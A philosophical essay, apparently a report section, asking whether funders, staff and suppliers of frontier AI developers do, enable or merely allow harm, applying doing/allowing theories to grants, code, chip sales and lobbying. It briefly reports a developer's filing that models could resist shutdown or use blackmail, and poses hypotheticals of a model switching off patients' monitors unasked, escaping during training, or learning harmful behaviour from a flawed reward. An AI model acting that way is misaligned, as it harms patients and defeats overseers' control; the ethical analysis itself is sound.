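# Do the funders, employees and suppliers of risky AI developers do harm, enable it or merely allow it?

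## What contributors give AI developers, and why the kind of involvement matters

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They need other people's money, staff who could earn a living elsewhere, and computing power on a scale that few firms can supply. If a developer wrongly exposes the public to serious danger, its funders, employees and suppliers have some part in that. Moral philosophers disagree about whether these contributors do harm, enable it or merely allow it, and the answer affects what they may morally continue to do.

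A foundation might give a developer a grant in the hope of making its work safer, as the American funder Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI in 2017. An engineer might take a job speeding up the training of the developer's next model, and a cloud company might sell the developer time on the computers in its data centres to run that training. If the model goes badly wrong after release and people die, nobody at the foundation or the cloud company will have chosen to release it, and the engineer will have been only one of many people with a say. Did these contributors kill anyone, help someone else to kill, or only fail to prevent the deaths?

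### Doing, enabling and allowing

A road accident shows the difference between doing, enabling and allowing harm. A drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian does harm, because he brings it about through his own conduct. His neighbour, who lent him the car although she could see he was drunk, enables the harm, because her act contributed to it only through what he then did. A man on the pavement who sees the pedestrian bleeding and walks on without phoning for an ambulance allows harm, because he fails to prevent a death he could have prevented.

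The neighbour enabled the harm by supplying means. A mechanic who had disconnected the breath-test lock on the driver's ignition would have enabled the harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped it. Some authors use "enabling" only for removing barriers, and they disagree about whether it belongs with doing or with allowing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* makes clear that these categories do not depend on what anyone wanted or how certain the result was. A driver who fatally hits someone without noticing has still killed them. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune intends the death but only allows it. A poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing has killed her victim if the victim dies. The poisoner is the important case for AI, because the harm in question is also uncertain. A contributor cannot show that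 he merely allows harm by pointing out that it will probably never happen, or that he would be horrified if it did.

### What a strict duty is

A negative duty is a duty not to harm others or contribute to their being harmed. A duty to aid is a duty to prevent or relieve harm that one is not responsible for. Most people think negative duties are stricter, meaning that breaching them is justified only if keeping them would require a larger sacrifice, or if breaching them would benefit others more.

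First, the kind of involvement seems to affect how much a person must give up to prevent a harm. A factory owner learns that her waste is poisoning a neighbour's well and that a filter costs $200,000. Most people would say that she must buy the filter or stop production. Suppose instead that the well is being poisoned by natural causes, and that she could save the neighbour by spending the same $200,000. Paying would be generous, but few would say that she must.

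Suppose the engineer can earn $600,000 a year at the developer or $250,000 elsewhere. If taking the job breaches a strict negative duty, the $350,000 difference does not excuse her, just as the price of the filter did not excuse the factory owner. If turning it down is only a way of helping to keep strangers safe, then doing so amounts to a gift of $350,000 a year, and ordinary morality does not demand gifts of that size. Nearly everything about what she owes therefore depends on how taking the job is classified, even though the facts about the job are the same either way.

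The stricter standard for doing harm also applies when the harm would benefit others. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a judge who can stop a riot that will kill five innocent people only if he frames and executes one innocent man. She thought it would be wrong for him to do so, even though it would save more lives.

### The case for stricter negative duties

Foot explains the difference by distinguishing negative rights, against interference, from positive rights, to aid or support. Interfering with someone typically takes more justification than withholding goods or services from him. The judge who frames the man interferes with him, while the judge who refuses withholds help from the five. This account describes a widely shared conviction well, but it does not yet explain why negative rights should be stronger.

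Warren Quinn tried to explain why in 1989. Suppose a person is trapped on a road, others stand to gain if someone drives over him, and morality treats killing and letting die alike. His objection then counts only when he would lose more than the others would gain. But the balance of losses already rules out killing him in those cases, so his objection never makes a difference. Quinn wrote that the person's body then "seems rather to belong to the human community", which may use it wherever it does the most good. For the body to be his, his say over it must sometimes override other people's greater needs.

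According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not identified anything special about negative rights. Ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half would also give some class of a person's wishes precedence. Fiona Woollard has tried to fill the gap with the idea of imposition, meaning that one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what properly belongs to another. Harming a stranger intrudes in this way. A moral rule against ever letting harm happen would also intrude, because it would put people's bodies and belongings at the service of whoever needed them. Woollard argues that for people to own their bodies or belongings, others must be forbidden to harm them, and they must sometimes be permitted to let harm happen.

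Woollard's version fits contributors better than Quinn's because it protects both parties: an engineer's working life belongs to her, but she isn't entitled to sacrifice the public's safety. It leaves open whether working for a developer counts as using her own working life or as intruding on the public's safety.

### Rachels's bathtub

James Rachels published the standard challenge in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and he invited readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. If so, killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and some other factor must explain the cases where it seems worse.

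Quinn replied that Smith and Jones may be equally bad even if negative duties are stricter. Strictness concerns what justifies breaking a duty, and neither man has any justification. He compared rights against intrusion into the home. A householder's right to keep out the police is easier to override than his right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden.

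Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equally bad. If the boy could be brought back to life only by killing the man in the bathroom, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill points out that the two men also had different options: Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith could not merely let him die. A third man who had both options and chose to drown the boy seems worse than either. Shelly Kagan objects more generally that even if Smith and Jones were equally bad, this would show nothing about other cases unless moral factors simply add up, and a factor might well matter in one setting but not in another.

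Of these replies, Quinn's is the most useful for contributors, because they are asking whether their contribution is justified. The foundation's staff may have excellent motives, and the engineer may worry a great deal about the risks. Their motives and worries affect how much anyone should blame them, but don't settle whether a good salary or a good cause is enough to make the contribution permissible.

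Judith Jarvis Thomson found a case that is harder for Foot to explain. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Turning it seems permissible, even though he would be killing one person rather than letting five die (Thomson herself later changed her mind). Kamm replies by imagining five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it, but he clearly must not turn it. So killing is still worse than letting die in Thomson's case, even though saving five lives outweighs the difference. A strict duty takes a lot to override, but it need not be absolute.

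A consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their results are, thinks it doesn't matter in itself whether a contributor does, enables or allows harm. Contributors can still be responsible for a catastrophe, but failing to prevent one is as serious as helping to cause it, so a rich bystander who never dealt with a developer may be as responsible as its investors. A consequentialist also permits contributing to a dangerous project whenever the world goes better with the contribution than without it. Jonathan Bennett also thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm morally irrelevant in itself. He explained its appeal by the fact that people can usually avoid killing more easily than they can avoid letting die, so for him it would matter how easily the engineer could have turned the job down.

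### What developers now receive

Investors give AI developers very large sums, and the form the money takes bears on whether they do harm, enable it or merely allow it. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which cites the company's closing announcement, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion worth at the same price.

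Not all of this went to Anthropic. Under the plan described in The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026), 2.9% of the shares on offer to the public came from existing holders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that describes a company's affairs before a public sale, warns on its cover that the company receives nothing from shares that others sell. Anyone who now buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange likewise pays the previous owner. Unlike buying new shares, buying existing ones does not fund a developer, but at most helps to hold up the price at which it can raise money later.

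OpenAI is still private. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) reports that the company announced a $122 billion round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, with Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank as the main investors and about $3 billion from individuals. Figures for its November round are less certain because they come from press reports that OpenAI had not confirmed in writing when the first appeared. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, puts that round at $15 billion, half of what the company first sought. It also puts OpenAI's total funding from Nvidia at about $30 billion and from SoftBank at about $65 billion.

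Several of the largest investors also sell developers the things they buy with the money. In Anthropic's private sale, Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. The seven companies' shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Nvidia and AMD, among others, and counts Google, Microsoft and Broadcom among its main infrastructure partners. TSMC's board also approved an investment of up to $500 million in Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

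Sales are much larger than these investments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor, over terms running into 2029. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at about $895 billion, largely for computing capacity and data centres. The seven companies' $26 billion is about 3% of that. So the cloud company in the opening example is a seller, not a benefactor, and if it also holds shares, it gains a second time when the developer grows.

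Such a seller probably couldn't claim with any confidence that its machines only answer customers' questions and have nothing to do with the dangerous part of the developer's work. Anthropic told investors, in the presentation that The Tribune summarised, that it treats its computing capacity as a shared pool, which it can direct to frontier research, model development, customer demand or its own use of Claude. Amazon is more closely involved. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it had signed for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, and it described Amazon's cloud business as its main cloud provider and "training partner".

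Contributors can also be further removed from a developer. AMD raised $4.75 billion from bond buyers in August 2026, weeks after committing up to $5 billion to Anthropic (Stanciuc 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). A pension fund that bought those bonds is two steps from a developer, whether or not its own money reached Anthropic.

Labour is harder to price. OpenAI's share awards to staff came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes. This average does not show how much one more engineer would add, but it suggests why a developer can afford to pay so much for one. Anthropic told investors that it may fail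 to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Developers also attract people who work on safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, even though he considered it a real concern that the company was already taking up too much of the safety community's talent (Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Besides pay, Anthropic's employees get a small formal say in the company. Under the share structure that Anthropic set out, staff vote on certain limited matters, while the founders together hold 50.1% of the general voting power. Nvidia has no such say, because its $10 billion of shares are non-voting.

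### The condition: serious and unjustified risk

Funders, employees and suppliers need no special defence if developers do nothing wrong. The report's question therefore arises only if developers impose a serious risk on the public and are not justified in doing so. These two claims need separate evidence, because a serious risk can be worth taking, as with some surgery.

Some of the evidence that the risks are serious comes from a developer. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Boston 25 News. The company added that AI might progress beyond its ability to evaluate new models and make them safe, now that its models contribute to its own research. It also acknowledged that models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to stay in operation,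 according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and admitted that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Some harm has already happened on a smaller scale. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that the group succeeded in a few cases. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic also cited more recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of AI systems' autonomy leading to unintended results. Such incidents are good evidence that safeguards fail and that models do things nobody asked them to do, but the claim that these failures could grow into a catastrophe is an extrapolation.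 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that extrapolation in September 2026, when he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

A sceptic can reasonably attribute some of the risks listed in Anthropic's share prospectus to legal caution, since companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News. Still, the risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, about 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages, about 15%, in SpaceX's prospectus. A company selling shares also has a motive to reassure investors, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the document plays the danger down quite a lot. The warnings show that a leading developer takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously enough to disclose it to investors and regulators. But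 they don't include a probability, and someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can regard every incident so far as an ordinary, if expensive, computer security problem.

The case that development is justified starts with its benefits. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and the company expects leaps in curing disease and higher productivity in every sector. It presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The underlying argument is that if others will build the technology anyway, and may take less care, it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Carlsmith accepts a version of this argument, though with less confidence than he would like. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was using the share sale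 to ask investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI, while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

The argument about competitors can justify at most a developer that is more careful than the rest, even when that requires sacrifice. thezvi's reading of the filing counts against Anthropic here, since he concludes that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. The appeal to benefits faces a different objection, which goes back to Quinn. A consequentialist can accept the risk if the expected gains exceed the expected losses. Someone who thines that people have a say over their own lives will add that those exposed to the risk never agreed to it, and that gains to others do not by themselves entitle a company to gamble with them. It helps the developers that many of the people at risk from AI, unlike the man trapped on the road, also stand to gain, some of them perhaps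 from a cure that would save their lives. Whether that is enough to justify the risk depends on how large the risk is and how careful the particular company is about it. The answer may therefore differ between developers, and an engineer with two offers could be right to treat them differently.

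## Classify the contribution as doing, enabling or allowing

Whether a contributor does, enables or allows harm depends on how the contribution led to the harm, so we first need to trace the steps between them. Suppose that forty patients die in a hospital because of an AI model, and that four contributors had helped its developer beforehand. A foundation gave the developer $20 million with no conditions, which the developer spent on training the model. An engineer on its staff wrote code that sped up the training. A chipmaker sold it 50,000 of the chips that did the computing. An investor spent $10 million on a campaign that defeated a bill that would have barred the developer from releasing the model until it passed an independent safety test. Without the campaign, the bill would have become law, and the model would have failed the test.

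### From the contribution to the deaths

The deaths could have come about in several ways. The developer might have sold the model to the hospital for setting drug doses, knowing that it often got them wrong. The decision to release the model would then be the last free choice before the patients died, and the model would have killed them much as a contaminated drug might. The hospital might instead have used the model to run its computers and told it to save electricity, and the model might have switched off the patients' monitors without anyone asking it to. Or a criminal might have used the model to lock the hospital's network and demand a ransom.

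In all three stories, the developer decides to train and release the model, but what happens next differs. If a criminal misuses the model, the developer's free choice and the criminal's both come between the foundation's grant and the deaths. If the model switches off the monitors, it is unclear whether this counts as another agent's choice or a machine malfunction. If the model had instead escaped from the developer's computers during training and then attacked the hospital, the investor would have played no part in the deaths, because the bill he defeated covered only release.

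According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons against doing harm that rest on the victim's status arguably apply to machines too. Reasons that rest on the agent's point of view may not apply if machines have no experiences. Woollard argued in 2023 that how to classify the conduct of people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. Most of the accounts that follow come from work on drownings, runaway carts and world trade. The verdicts on AI contributors are inferences from those accounts, not the philosophers' own conclusions.

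Counting everyone whose actions were necessary for a harm as a contributor includes far too many people. It would include the engineer's old mathematics teacher, since she could not have written the code without him. Barry and Øverland's *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?* makes the same point about governments. Few would say that a rich country kills people by spending heavily on its own schools or roads, even when it knows that the money could have saved hundreds of lives abroad.

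Comparing what someone did with the best thing he could have done is no better. The philosopher Thomas Pogge holds that rich countries contribute to harm when they impose trade rules that foreseeably leave many more people in severe poverty than feasible alternatives would. Barry and Øverland test this view on a poor country where 10,000 people a year die of poverty if there is no trade, 6,000 under free trade and 2,000 under rules that favour the poor. On Pogge's view, a rich country that agrees to free trade contributes to 4,000 deaths, even though it has also prevented 4,000. If it had refused to trade, 10,000 would have died and it would have contributed to none of the deaths. By the same reasoning, a foundation whose conditions made a developer somewhat safer would contribute to harm because it could have insisted on stricter ones, while a foundation that gave nothing would not. That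 can't be right, so the classification has to depend on how an act led to a harm and not only on how many people would otherwise be alive.

### Where a harmful sequence begins

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot starts from the idea behind a coroner's verdict, that a death results from a particular sequence of events. If someone dies of poison, whoever put it in his drink started that sequence and is, in her special sense, the agent of his death.

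The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four relations, in Foot's work as a whole, that a person can have to a harmful sequence of events. A cart on a hill illustrates them. A woman initiates the sequence if she pushes the cart so that it rolls down and injures someone. She sustains it if the cart is slowing to a halt and she pushes it again. She enables the harm if she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, and she forbears to prevent the harm if she could put a rock in the cart's path but doesn't. For Foot, people who initiate or sustain a sequence do harm, and those who enable it or forbear to prevent it merely allow harm. She doesn't draw the line between acting and failing to act. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the play rather than letting it be spoiled, and the woman who removes the rock only allows the injury, even though she acts.

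Someone who supplies means is hard to place in this scheme, because the answer depends on when the fatal sequence began. If it began when the developer released the model, then the foundation, the engineer and the chipmaker had all finished their part before there was any sequence to sustain. If it began with the training, the engineer helped to initiate it. The foundation might have sustained it, if its $20 million kept a half-finished training run going when the developer was about to abandon it for lack of cash. According to Woollard's survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Foot would treat this as doing harm because someone who keeps a dying sequence going initiates a new stage of it.

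Someone else released the model, but that doesn't settle the matter in the contributors' favour. Foot thought that having a person killed isn't strictly killing him but seems morally just the same. But someone who hires a killer chooses the death and gets another person to carry it out, whereas the foundation didn't ask for anyone's death and had no say over the release.

AI contributors nearly always act before a dangerous model exists, and if Woollard is right, that timing counts neither for nor against them. She concludes in her survey that whether someone does or allows harm depends on whether the harmful sequence is suitably independent of what the person did, not on which came first, though she adds that Foot never fully explained what makes a sequence independent. A contributor might still object that nobody was in danger at the time, and Foot's wording could encourage this defence.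 Woollard's *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) quotes Foot as requiring a sequence "already in train" for forbearing to prevent harm, which suggests that people can only allow harms that are already on their way. Quinn's counterexample is a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He allows the death, but it would be odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left.

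### Contributing by acting

Quinn's account doesn't require us to decide where a sequence begins. He classifies people by their most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, they do harm, and if it is a failure to act, they allow harm. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates this with a mountain rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital when he sees a third man in the path of a rolling boulder. If he drives on, his driving helps to explain the third man's death only because it explains why he didn't stop. His most direct contribution is his failure to help, so he allows the death. If the boulder is instead blocking the road and he pushes it onto the third man to get past, his most direct contribution is the push, so he does harm.

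The foundation made a grant and later failed to object when the developer released the model. The grant led to the deaths by paying for the training, not by explaining the foundation's silence. The foundation's most direct contribution is therefore an action, so on Quinn's account the foundation does harm, as do the engineer, the chipmaker and the investor.

Quinn made one exception for people who fail to act. A passenger is on a train that is taking her to rescue some drowning people when she sees a man tied to the track ahead. She could stop the train but doesn't, because she wants to reach her destination. Quinn thinks that she kills the man, since the train is acting on her behalf. If she'd had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded someone else doing so, she would only have let him die. A cloud company could face a similar choice if it discovered that a model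 on its machines was attacking hospitals. If it leaves the machines on because it wants them to keep earning fees, Quinn's reasoning suggests that it does harm by failing to switch them off, apart from any harm it did by renting them out. If it fails to switch them off only because its staff are dealing with a fire, it allows the harm. A chipmaker that has sold its chips outright cannot switch them off, so only the sale needs classifying.

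Bennett objected that Quinn's test works only for people who already know which behaviour counts as action. It doesn't explain, for example, why pushing the boulder isn't simply a failure to leave it where it was. This is a serious gap in the theory but makes little difference here, because everyone would count paying, coding, selling and lobbying as actions. A bigger drawback for AI is that the test counts too many people as doing harm. The company that supplied the developer's electricity and the landlord who rented it an office also contributed by acting, so under the test they do harm just as the foundation does. The test doesn't distinguish them from someone who pushes a boulder onto a man.

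### Sequences with a gap

Barry and Øverland accept that acting matters, but they say that doing harm requires both a relevant action and a complete causal process. Someone's action is relevant if explaining how he was relevant to the harm involves mentioning something he did. The process is complete if an unbroken sequence of events runs from his action to the harm. A rich country that pollutes the sea, so that people in a poor country die from eating toxic fish, meets both conditions and does harm. If there were poor people on Venus and nobody on Earth helped them, neither condition would be met, and the people on Earth would only be failing to prevent harm. Someone enables harm if he acts but no complete process connects his action to the harm.

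A complete process can begin with the release of stored energy as well as with a push, so someone who opens a dam and floods the town below does harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, discusses another of Barry and Øverland's cases, in which a rock holds a cart in place at the top of a hill. A woman who removes that rock does harm. But if the cart is already rolling and she removes a rock further down that would have stopped it, she only enables harm, because no process runs from her through the cart to the victim.

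Woollard asks what pushing something and releasing it have in common that makes both part of a complete process. She also doubts that energy explains this, since donating through internet banking or passing a new law can be part of an intact sequence too. If she is right, the foundation cannot defend itself by saying it only moved numbers between bank accounts.

Her alternative is that people do harm when a complete sequence of substantial facts leads from their behaviour to the victim. Barry (2019) explains in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* that she counts a fact as substantial if it is positive or goes against what people normally take for granted. The cart's rolling downhill is a substantial fact, but the absence of a rock in its way usually isn't, so that absence is only a condition for the harm and not part of the sequence that caused it.

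The exception is a barrier that the victim has a claim on. In Woollard's example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope, and a parked car will stop it. Bob does harm if he drives away Victor's car, but merely allows harm if the car is Bob's own. The difference affects what Bob may do to save himself. If Bob needs to get to hospital with a snake bite, Woollard thinks he may take his own car and leave Victor exposed, but may not take Victor's.

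Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both cases. Taking Victor's car is worse because it also violates his property rights, but it is still the same kind of act. Similarly, letting someone die to avoid a trivial loss is worse than letting someone die to save one's own legs, but both are the same kind of act. Barry also wants to classify conduct without relying on earlier moral judgements about who owns what. This helps in classifying AI contributors, because people who disagree about what the public is entitled to can still agree on who enabled a harm. But if we classify conduct this way, we learn less about how wrong it was from knowing that it enabled harm.

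### Taking away a safety net

Philosophers have argued about enabling mostly in connection with people who remove a barrier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four cases that pull in different directions:

- *Impoverished Village.* A man has given his accountant full control of his money. He learns that, through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to save people in a remote village, and he phones to stop it.
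- *Hospital.* A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator. Five more patients arrive who will die without it, and the doctor disconnects the first patient in order to save them.
- *Burning Building.* Someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put there, and an enemy of his pulls the net away.
- *Gallows.* An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever.

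The man on the phone and the doctor seem to allow deaths, while the enemy and whoever pulls the lever seem to kill. Yet all four remove something that was keeping people alive or would have kept them alive.

Quinn and Bennett say that all four do harm, because people die as a result of something each of them did. They then have to explain why the man who keeps his own money doesn't look like a killer. In their favour, Jonathan Schaffer noticed that pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by, in effect, removing a barrier. If nobody could do harm by removing a barrier, many shootings would not count as killings.

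Samuel Rickless defends the opposite view, which people usually attribute to Foot as well, that removing a barrier only ever allows harm. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement about the net. He argues that a passer-by who moved it to catch five other people would merely allow the first person to die. He treats *Gallows* differently because nothing was threatening the man until someone pulled the lever, so pulling it started a new sequence.

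*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* tests the explanation from malice by keeping the motive the same. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, trapped at the top of another burning building. If he moves his own net, he seems merely to allow the person who jumped to die. If he takes a net that belongs to that person, he seems to kill him. He wants to save his wife in both cases, so malice cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that it matters who is entitled to the barrier. But Barry's reply to Woollard shows that entitlement might affect how wrong the act is without changing what kind of act it is.

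The cases have led others to a mixed view, on which removing a barrier is sometimes doing and sometimes allowing. Woollard takes this view, and so does Jeff McMahan. McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looks for empirical criteria that would settle such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his three factors:

1. whether the person who ends the aid or protection is the one who provided it;
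2. whether the protection is self-sustaining or requires more from that person;
3. whether it is already operative.

On McMahan's account, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs continued support or isn't yet operative. Otherwise he does the harm. The man on the phone allows the deaths because he was providing the money and it hadn't yet reached the village. The doctor allows her patient's death because she was providing the respirator and it needed her continued support. The enemy who removes the net kills, because he didn't provide it. A firefighter who moves his own net to catch two other people allows the first person to die, because nobody had landed in it yet. McMahan also lets a team count as the provider, so the same is true if a second firefighter moves the net.

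*Gallows* is a difficult case for his view. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor, the trapdoor arguably depends on continued use of that person's property and so is not self-sustaining. Pulling the lever would then merely allow the hanging, which is hard to believe.

Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Barry and Øverland put removing barriers in a category of its own, but they disagree about how bad it is. Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who removes them. Hall calls it denying resources, and thinks how bad it is depends largely on who has a right to the resource. He also argues that rights against ordinary harm exist before politics, but that the rules about denying resources don't rest on such rights. Barry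 and Øverland treat it as enabling harm, which they think is harder to justify than allowing harm but easier than doing it.

Their evidence for a separate category comes partly from surveys. According to Woollard, everyone agrees that a woman who pushes a cart into someone does harm, whatever she knew. People disagree about whether she does harm if she instead removes a rock from the cart's path. They are more likely to say she does if she knew the victim would be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone. Fiery Cushman and colleagues likewise found that moral judgements affect whether people see something as doing or allowing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who already thinks a developer is reckless will therefore probably be quicker to say that its funders do harm. One way to guard against this is to imagine the same steps with a more sympathetic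 recipient. If a foundation gave $20 million to a hospital charity, which spent the money on a scanner that turned out to be deadly, would the foundation have killed anyone?

### Four contributions to a developer

The accounts agree on almost none of the four contributions:

| Account | Unrestricted grant | Code for a training run | Sale of chips | Defeating a safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Doing if the harmful sequence includes training; otherwise unclear | Doing if the harmful sequence includes training; otherwise unclear | Doing if the harmful sequence includes training; otherwise unclear | Allowing |
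| Quinn | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Woollard | Doing, unless the developer's choice breaks the sequence | Doing, unless the developer's choice breaks the sequence | Doing, unless the developer's choice breaks the sequence | Allowing, unless the victims had a claim to the law |
| McMahan | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Doing |
| Hanser | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Preventing people from being saved |
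| Hall | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Denying a resource |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling, or doing if the code itself makes the model dangerous | Enabling | Enabling |

McMahan's factors and Hanser's and Hall's categories are about barriers, and only the investor plainly removed one. The other three contributors supplied means, which much of the literature on enabling does not discuss. If the developer's lack of money counted as a barrier that the grant removed, then every gift, sale and hour of work would also remove a barrier, and there would be little point in having the category.

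Barry and Øverland say that a country enables harm when it sells arms to a regime that uses them to do severe harm, because it gives the regime the direct means to do so. They also say that a country enables harm when it buys natural resources from an oppressive regime, because the regime can spend the money on its security forces. The chipmaker resembles the arms seller, because the developer used the chips directly. The foundation resembles the buyer of resources, because the developer had to spend its money on something else first. The comparison supports calling both of them enablers, but it doesn't show that they act as badly as an arms dealer, since weapons are made to hurt people and the same chips could have been used to forecast the weather.

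Arms sales also show that physical contact with the victim cannot distinguish doing harm from enabling it. The seller's bullets hit people, but the seller only enables the killing, because the buyer's decision to fire comes between the sale and the deaths. Woollard's main disagreement with Barry and Øverland about the grant and the chips is over whether the developer's decision to release a model separates its contributors from the harm in the same way. Every step from the foundation's bank transfer to the deaths is a positive fact, so on Woollard's account the foundation does harm unless the developer's decision breaks the sequence. Quinn's disagreement with Barry and Øverland is simpler, because he thinks that having acted is enough for the foundation to count as doing harm.

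The engineer is the hardest of the three to classify, because two engineers with the same job title and salary can belong in different categories depending on what they did. If an engineer's code only made training faster, she supplied a tool, much as the chipmaker did. But suppose her code was meant to reward the model for saving electricity, and a mistake in it led the model to learn to switch off medical equipment, killing patients. A process then runs from her code, through the model, to the deaths. Her colleagues still decided to run the code and release the model, but it is much less natural to say that she merely enabled the deaths. An engineer who personally launches a system that goes on to kill people is closer still to the man who opens the dam.

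The accounts disagree most about the investor, even though they discuss his kind of case most. Quinn says he did harm because he acted, and on McMahan's factors he did harm because he took away protection he had not provided. Foot and Rickless would say he allowed harm, because the danger came from the developer. For Barry and Øverland, he enabled harm, like a country whose tariffs enable deaths by blocking trade that would have prevented them by lifting people out of poverty.

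On Woollard's account, the classification depends on whether the patients had a claim to the law, and needing it is not enough. Their claim would be stronger if the law had been in force for years and hospitals had relied on it when buying software than if it was still a bill. As citizens, they might also have a claim that nobody should defeat the bill by bribery or lies. Hanser would think the investor's conduct worse than merely allowing harm, since the law was not the investor's to withhold. Hall's category seems to fit the investor particularly well, because a safety law is a protection that exists only through politics.

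The investor didn't defeat the bill himself, which complicates all of these verdicts. He paid for a campaign, and legislators voted. Suppose the legislators had instead repealed an existing law. They had provided that protection, and it needed continued enforcement, so McMahan's factors suggest that they merely allowed harm. It would be strange if the investor did harm while the people who repealed the law only allowed it. McMahan could avoid this by treating them as a team, but honest legislators don't act on an investor's behalf. His factors seem better suited to nets and respirators than to laws. They may be more useful for a safety researcher who resigns, since she withdraws protection that she provided.

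Contributors may later have a chance to prevent the harm, and failing to take it needs classifying separately. In an example of Nathan Hanna's, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. If she says nothing, she allows her earlier act to become a killing. This seems worse than ordinary allowing, because she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But it seems less bad than doing harm. Someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one. Yet if five people were about to drink the tea, and she could warn them only by driving over and killing someone lying unconscious on the road, she would have to let them drink it. The engineer may be in a similar position if she discovers the mistake in her code after the model's release.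 If writing the code counts as doing harm, she has a stronger duty to raise the alarm than a colleague who merely noticed the mistake.

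## Decide how strict the duty against enabling harm is

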